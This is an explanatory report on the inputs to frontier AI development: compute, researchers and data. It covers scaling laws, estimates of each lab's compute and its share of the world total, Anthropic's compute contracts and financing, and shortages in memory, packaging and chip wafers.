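# Inputs to frontier AI development: compute, researchers and data, and which of them are becoming scarcer

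## What goes into a frontier AI model, and when does an input hold progress back?

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a developer that trains such models. Building one takes computing power (compute), skilled researchers and training data. Most of the data is text, which labs count in tokens, chunks somewhat shorter on average than an English word. Labs can buy more of each input, but the speed and price vary widely, and a shortage of one can waste money spent on the others.

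Few organisations work at this level. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's inputs, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The Google and Meta labs share their parent companies' chips with the rest of the business. Universities now do very little of this work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models to industry alone and one to academia. The biggest labs have stopped publishing the size of their models and datasets, so many figures about them are outside estimates.

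### From experiment to product

Work on a model begins long before the training run that produces it. Researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data (training material that AI models write or rewrite), and train models they never release. This stage requires both researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them.

Most research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings allow a similar estimate. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit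 idle more often during experiments. A model with a smaller final run can still take more compute to develop. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but probably more over its whole development.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. This stage needs the most data, trillions of tokens according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. Fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, needs only millions of examples, but people have to select them carefully.

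In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. For data, RL needs problems with checkable solutions, or interactive environments in which the model can act, rather than raw text. It also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because much of the work is generating the model's attempts.

Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. It uses compute and engineers' time but no training data, and it competes with research for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's chip-user estimates, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D.

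Company accounts give a rough idea of what the inputs cost. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Neither this breakdown nor the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai list data separately, so data is the hardest of the three inputs to track through spending.

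### How compute and data grow together

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. To process one token, a model with $N$ parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, $4N$. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore counted $6N$ operations per token. Over $D$ training tokens, the compute $C$ comes to

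$$C \approx 6ND$$

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, advising that a lab with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss (the model's prediction error) to a formula:

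$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Balancing these two terms gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Since the fitted exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to each other, parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

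Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times the tokens ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$) and 3.2 times the parameters, and a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the tokens. The team used three methods, which gave a token increase of between 3.2 and 3.5 times for a tenfold compute budget. It traced part of its disagreement with the earlier work to the learning-rate schedule, a training setting. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

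The team then tested the rule by training a model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but labs no longer treat it as a target. It gives the best result for a fixed *training* budget, and a lab with many users also pays for inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. The best ratio also seems to vary with the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for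 better data. The square-root relation still holds as long as the ratio, whatever its value, stays constant while budgets grow. This relation is the basic reason why growth in compute creates demand for data.

### Binding constraints

The binding constraint is the input on which an extra dollar would raise output most. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 experiments a month but only enough researchers to design 60. It runs 60, and more chips wouldn't change that, but one more design would allow one more experiment. Compute and researchers are complements here because each is useful only alongside the other, so the scarcer one limits how many experiments the lab can run.

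Now suppose an AI system can design experiments, and designing one takes as much compute as running one. The 40 idle units of compute are then enough for 20 more experiments, each using one unit for design and one to run, which brings the total to 80. After that, an extra unit of compute adds half an experiment. So does an extra human design, because it frees a unit that the AI system would have used. The two inputs have become substitutes, and the lab should buy whichever is cheaper. How far real labs can make this swap depends on a number economists call the elasticity of substitution, and its value is disputed.

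ARI treats the inputs as strict complements, saying that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". In pretraining they are less strictly complementary, and the loss formula gives an idea of how much less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.35 for both penalties to recover the ratio of 20. With that value, half of the removable loss in a model that starts at the best balance comes from its limited size and half from its limited data. The table shows how much removable loss remains as compute grows, first with tokens growing alongside parameters, then with the number of tokens fixed and all the new compute going into a bigger model.

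| Compute | Loss remaining, tokens grow | Loss remaining, tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 67% | 72% |
| 100× | 45% | 60% |
| 1,000× | 30% | 54% |

If a lab increases compute tenfold without adding new data, the lack of data slows progress only a little at first. By the third tenfold increase, the lab is spending enormous sums for almost no improvement, because the model's loss cannot fall below half its starting value. A data shortage can therefore begin well before it looks serious.

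The formula assumes that a model trains on each piece of text only once. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on a small fixed dataset and found that the penalty for limited data grew with model size, which the formula rules out. Their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain, but the right-hand column may well be too favorable to the largest models.

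The input that limits progress can also change over time. Serving a model takes both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of arithmetic is growing 3.4-fold a year and its supply of bandwidth 4.1-fold. Bandwidth is the tighter limit today for long requests, such as those in software engineering. If both trends hold, arithmetic will eventually become the tighter limit because its supply is growing more slowly.

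### Signs that a constraint is tightening

A rising price is the obvious sign that an input is scarce. The rent on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on one-year contracts, according to the index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Supply was growing too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But demand grew faster, with rough proxies for token use growing about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's analysis of the compute crunch. The price of compute can therefore rise even when labs have more of it than ever.

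Price estimates also vary by source. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources who put the increase since October at half to three-quarters of SemiAnalysis's figure. List prices for on-demand chips are less reliable, because providers leave them unchanged for long periods and then change them sharply. Rents have also risen at different rates for different chips. By autumn 2026, they were up 160% since January for the H200 but only 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

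Waiting times for computing capacity are harder to manipulate, and in the spring of 2026 they were long. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. But some of those bookings were made early for fear of higher prices. When cloud companies expect prices to rise, they order early, which lengthens the queue and pushes prices up further, so a long wait overstates how much computing customers need right now.

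A third sign is the share of supply already taken. The rental market looked exhausted by this measure too, since on-demand chips of every type were sold out. But Epoch AI estimates that the five richest frontier labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a lab that can outbid other users still has room to grow after the market as a whole has sold out.

Rationing inside a lab is more direct evidence of scarcity, because it shows researchers going without compute. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that the company had known compute scarcity for years and that its most intense internal conversations were about who gets compute. But rationing can also reflect priorities, since a company with plenty of chips may still leave one team short if it wants them for something else. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured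 by July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that.

The last sign that an input is scarce is spending on substitutes for it. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This could reflect a shortage of engineers, but it could equally reflect agents becoming good enough to be worth using whether or not engineers were scarce. Data on hiring and pay over the same months would help distinguish the two explanations.

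### Public data, gated data and the meanings of "scarce"

The text that labs collect from the open web lacks several of these signs. It has no price, labs do not queue for it, and copying it does not use it up. Whether it is scarce depends on which text is meant and how scarcity is defined.

Public data is material that anyone can read on the open web without paying or logging in. It can be copyrighted, so a free newspaper article is public data even though the newspaper owns the rights to it. Gated data is material that a lab can get only with the holder's consent, through payment, contract, login or employment. ARI's examples of proprietary data include private code repositories, records of financial transactions and companies' internal communications. ARI also describes Chinese platforms that admit only users with a Chinese phone number tied to a verified identity. Public data can become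 gated, as when a forum starts to require a login to read its archive.

An input can be scarce because the stock is small, because the stock grows slowly, because access is restricted, or because the price is high. Often an input is scarce in one of these ways but not another. AI chips are expensive to rent although their supply is growing fast. Public text is free to read, but labs want more of it as their compute grows, and people don't write faster to meet that demand. Leading researchers' claim of "peak data", which Stanford HAI describes as the exhaustion of high-quality human text and web data, is about the stock that labs can reach, and it leaves out most data behind logins and contracts. A bank's internal records may run to billions of documents, grow every day and cost almost nothing to copy, but no lab can get them if the bank will not sell.

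## How much compute do the leading labs have, and how long can it keep growing?

Compute is easier to track than researchers or data because the labs' chips and electricity come from other companies, many of which publish accounts. The labs rarely say how many chips they use. The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) and a more detailed model released in September.

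Both count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). To convert a fleet of chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

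### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI says the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses has roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert capacity into a number of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and networking equipment, so a gigawatt can run roughly 690,000 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. A gigawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

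On those numbers, 1.9 GW would amount to 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier, which gives about 1.7 million.

At the going price of chip-hours, OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion would pay for about 1.6 million chips. This supports the estimate based on 1.9 GW of power capacity, since the two methods share few inputs. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment, as Epoch AI believes, or whole buildings with their cooling. Epoch AI gives the second reading a 10% chance, and it would lower the total to just over a million. The estimate also probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those could raise the total by as much as 25%, but OpenAI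 can't use them for research.

### The other four labs

In May, Epoch AI said only that Anthropic probably had a million or more H100 equivalents, and that the compute of DeepMind and Meta's lab was hard to separate from that of their parent companies. The September model gives a central estimate and a 90% range for each lab's compute at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
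|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
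| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

The Anthropic figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since about half of it consists of Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e alone. With the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere, a total of around a million H100e is plausible even without OpenAI's figure.

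To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which it estimates 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 57% of the internal half and 35% of the cloud half, since business customers reach Gemini through Google Cloud. That gives DeepMind 46% of the running chips, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The share used by Meta's lab is also hard to estimate, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram need large numbers of AI chips too. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at about half of the company's running chips and calls that figure rough.

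The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. The labs' share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, 16 million were running and the five labs had 38% of them. If chips take two quarters, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, so the five labs' share was probably under half.

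All of these numbers are almost a year old, and the fleets have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. In May, Epoch AI expected both companies' compute to grow about fourfold over the year, which would give OpenAI around 7 million H100e.

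### Experiments, final runs and inference

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Of that, $5 billion went to R&D, and the final training runs of released models made up roughly 7% of the total. In 2025, R&D compute spending rose to about $8 billion, but its share of total compute spending fell to about half.

In a March 2026 study, Denain and Wu found that final runs took less than 30% of R&D compute spending at all three companies. They had to estimate the cost of each run, so they divided the number of operations it needed by the speed that chips achieve in practice, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on a single video model, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share would fall from 22.6% to about 12%.

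A company that can learn from its rivals what works should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. But Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is about the same as OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

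Anthropic published much better figures in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the rest went to free access for the public.

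Anthropic also says in the prospectus that customers want more than its compute can supply. It runs all its chips as a single pool, so in principle it could serve more of those customers by running fewer experiments. The shortage for customers therefore partly results from how much compute Anthropic chooses to use for developing future models.

### The headroom argument

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the lab's share of the total rises, and that share can't rise forever. The lab's headroom is how much further its share can rise.

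Suppose a group of labs has a share $s_0$ of the world's compute. Its compute grows by a factor $g_L$ each year and the world's by a factor $g_W$. After $t$ years its share is

$$s(t) = s_0 \left(\frac{g_L}{g_W}\right)^t$$

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute at 15% to 20% for the end of 2025. Its example starts at 20%. If the two companies' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five.

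The world's installed computing power may not keep tripling each year, however. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The last column of the table shows the calculation with this lower rate.

| Years | Share if the world's compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
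| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

With slower world growth, the two companies would use up most of their headroom in three years instead of five, but their own growth may slow too. OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Allowing for more efficient chips, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's share would again rise by about a third each year, which would put the timetable back at five years.

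The limit is probably well below 100%. Other companies have reserved much of the world's compute under long contracts, and they use it for recommendation systems, image generation, biology and smaller language models. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are also competing for what remains. If all five labs gained share at the pace in Epoch AI's example, their combined share would rise from 38% to more than 80% in under three years.

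AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, has held up well so far. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so reaching 100 million on time would take almost exactly the predicted growth rate, and recent growth has been faster. The forecast also predicts that the largest two or three labs will each use 15% to 20% of the world's compute, which would leave them much less room to increase their share than they have now.

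### What happens when the headroom is gone

Once the labs have most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip and data-centre industries do. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend $730 billion on construction and equipment (capital expenditure, or capex) in 2026, up 78% on 2025, according to SEC-API.io's *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP.

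Not all of that money adds computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of it goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Amazon raised its planned spending for the year from about $200 billion to $220 billion, partly because memory had become more expensive.

Without any headroom, quadrupling compute every year would require annual capex to rise by a factor of about 2.3 to 3 each year. The lower figure applies if each dollar keeps going about 1.8 times as far as the year before, as it did in 2025, when capex at the largest cloud companies rose about 70% and the world's compute tripled. The higher figure applies if chips improve at their slower long-run rate, about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual capex would reach between $5 trillion and $10 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would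 be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

This would slow the growth of compute without ending it, because even with flat capex, the stock of chips would grow for years and new chips would keep improving. Demand from the labs might also raise production faster than past trends suggest. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much computing power as it shipped in the previous quarter, and more than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. A single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, though, and shortages of memory, advanced packaging and electricity all limit how much production can speed up.

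### The contracts of 2026

Labs gain a larger share of the world's compute by signing contracts long before they need the capacity. Anthropic's prospectus describes its deals in unusual detail. These are the five largest deals with a stated amount.

| Partner | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs on five-year leases | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
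| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Google | TPU capacity, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips, November 2026 to May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

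Tom's Hardware puts the total at about $800 billion, including the smaller deals and an estimate for further TPUs. A month earlier, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* had reported $518 billion, based on a confidential draft. About 80% of that sum either could not be canceled or was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Some of the later increase came from existing partners. For example, the ceiling on the SpaceXAI deal rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

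Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW, and its agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 GW from 2027, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW in total at the end of 2025.

The SpaceXAI deal is different because it moves existing compute from one frontier lab to another. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its larger neighbour Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At full delivery, expected in December, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, nearly as much as it was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. The deal increases Anthropic's share of the world's compute, but much of the gain comes from another of the five labs, so it uses up less of their joint headroom.

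OpenAI also added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026 to its existing suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It has committed about $750 billion to compute through 2030, according to SEC-API.io's survey.

Such contracts are risky because the labs have to guess demand one or two years ahead. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, explained in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different compute needs. A lab that buys too much could go bankrupt, and one that buys too little has to turn customers away or pay more for short-term capacity.

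### Is money the real limit?

Some people in the industry think capital is the scarce input. A sponsored article at The Information, titled "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a typical data centre of that size at $38 billion. Even at that lower price, OpenAI's growth from 1.9 GW to 12 GW would cost about $380 billion. The article draws on executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have to raise large sums to build. But Lambda's finance chief says in the article that timing can be a bigger problem than capital, because data centres take years to build and demand arrives much faster.

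Anthropic is a good test of this view because it arranged much of its financing before its revenue took off. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Developers at five sites borrowed another $15.2 billion for the buildings, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

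Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Lenders were thus willing to take a risk on Anthropic directly, though most of the money came with a guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

Anthropic's position has strengthened since then. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand before the November share sale, which raised another $81 billion. Anthropic has all this cash and still can't serve all its customers, so it is currently short of chips, not money. More spending by one lab would mostly bid existing capacity away from other users.

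Growth over several years is less certain. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year. That is more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue, and if revenue growth stalled, its cash would not last long. Investors are also more selective than Anthropic's case suggests. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

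The suppliers are already under financial strain. Smaller cloud companies have $45 billion to $50 billion available to pay for the $165 billion to $175 billion of construction they have contracted to do, and the premium CoreWeave pays over benchmark interest rates rose from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points in five months. Even the largest cloud companies' capex was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The labs depend on these companies to build for them and, in some cases, to guarantee their debts. A shortage of money is therefore more likely to slow the labs through their suppliers than through their own finances, and the danger will be greatest when the headroom runs out and growth requires much more construction.

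A lab can also choose to delay training. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

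## What limits the supply of AI chips?

An AI chip contains parts from a handful of companies, and the scarcest part limits how many chips can be made. A factory, or fab, prints processor circuits onto a silicon wafer, which is then cut into dozens of pieces called dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor die. Advanced packaging joins the two. In CoWoS, the version used by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished chip needs a server, a building and electricity.

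Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on these parts, estimating how much of each the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use.

| Part | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Two to three years for a new fab |
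| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in late 2025 | Several years for a new plant |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Nearly all in early 2025, then 80–85% | Capacity nearly doubled during 2025 |

Suppose the industry has $W$ logic wafers, $M$ gigabytes of HBM and $P$ wafers of packaging capacity, and one chip needs $w$, $m$ and $p$ of them. The number of chips it can make is then

$$\min\left(\frac{W}{w},\ \frac{M}{m},\ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

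Making more of a part increases chip output only if that part is the scarcest relative to the amount each chip needs. A change in chip design can shift the shortage from one part to another. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and its newer B300 carries 288, so memory makers have to produce about twice as much HBM to supply the same number of chips.

Shortages in chip production take time to affect buyers. Epoch AI estimates that a processor die is ready about ten weeks before the designer sells the finished chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A memory shortage in one quarter therefore mostly reduces chip sales in the next.

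### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used almost everything TSMC could package. TSMC quickly expanded its CoWoS capacity, from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, and the designers' share of it fell. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. TrendForce also expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year, so packaging is still in short supply, but much less so than before.

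The supply of memory tightened as packaging became easier to get. The four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept climbing until they were using nearly all of it. Part of that jump came from new US export controls, which closed the Chinese market after Samsung had shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to customers there in December 2024 alone. The designers' share would have risen even if they had bought no more memory than before.

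Rising spending is better evidence that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%. Some of the extra money bought more memory per chip. But buyers have also reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines, which they would be unlikely to do if they could buy enough memory at the market price.

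In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the memory shortage was likely to last through 2027, but Samsung and SK Hynix now expect it to last longer. According to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), Samsung said in October that customers had already booked all its 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, and that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

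SK Hynix and Samsung both gain if customers expect the memory shortage to last, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Still, Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung's long-term agreements with ten large customers cover 60% to 70% of its capacity.

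Memory makers can't simply switch their factories to HBM, because a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to 虎嗅网's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026). The next generations of HBM will need even more, since Samsung says their dies will be larger and have more metal layers. New factories are slow to build. A $13 billion SK Hynix plant isn't due to start production until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. The shortage is also partly due to memory makers cutting investment in 2023 and 2024, after overbuilding had led to heavy losses.

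### Why logic may be next

In 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones, PCs and networking chips, who used most of the supply. They could not do the same for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging, because these have few other uses and so there were few other buyers to outbid.

That room is shrinking as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 3 nm wafers made up about 41% of the world's leading-edge wafers at the end of 2025. The four designers' 11% of all leading-edge wafers would have been about 27% of the 3 nm supply if all their chips had used that process. Two more doublings of AI demand from that level would exceed the entire 3 nm supply of late 2025.

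Early in 2026, TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips, according to sources cited by Maruccia in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. In October its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their forecasts while TSMC expands, as 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

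TSMC is now building faster. It plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, and it has brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. But another 3 nm fab, announced in October, won't start mass production until the first half of 2028, so a decision to build today won't increase the supply of chips next year.

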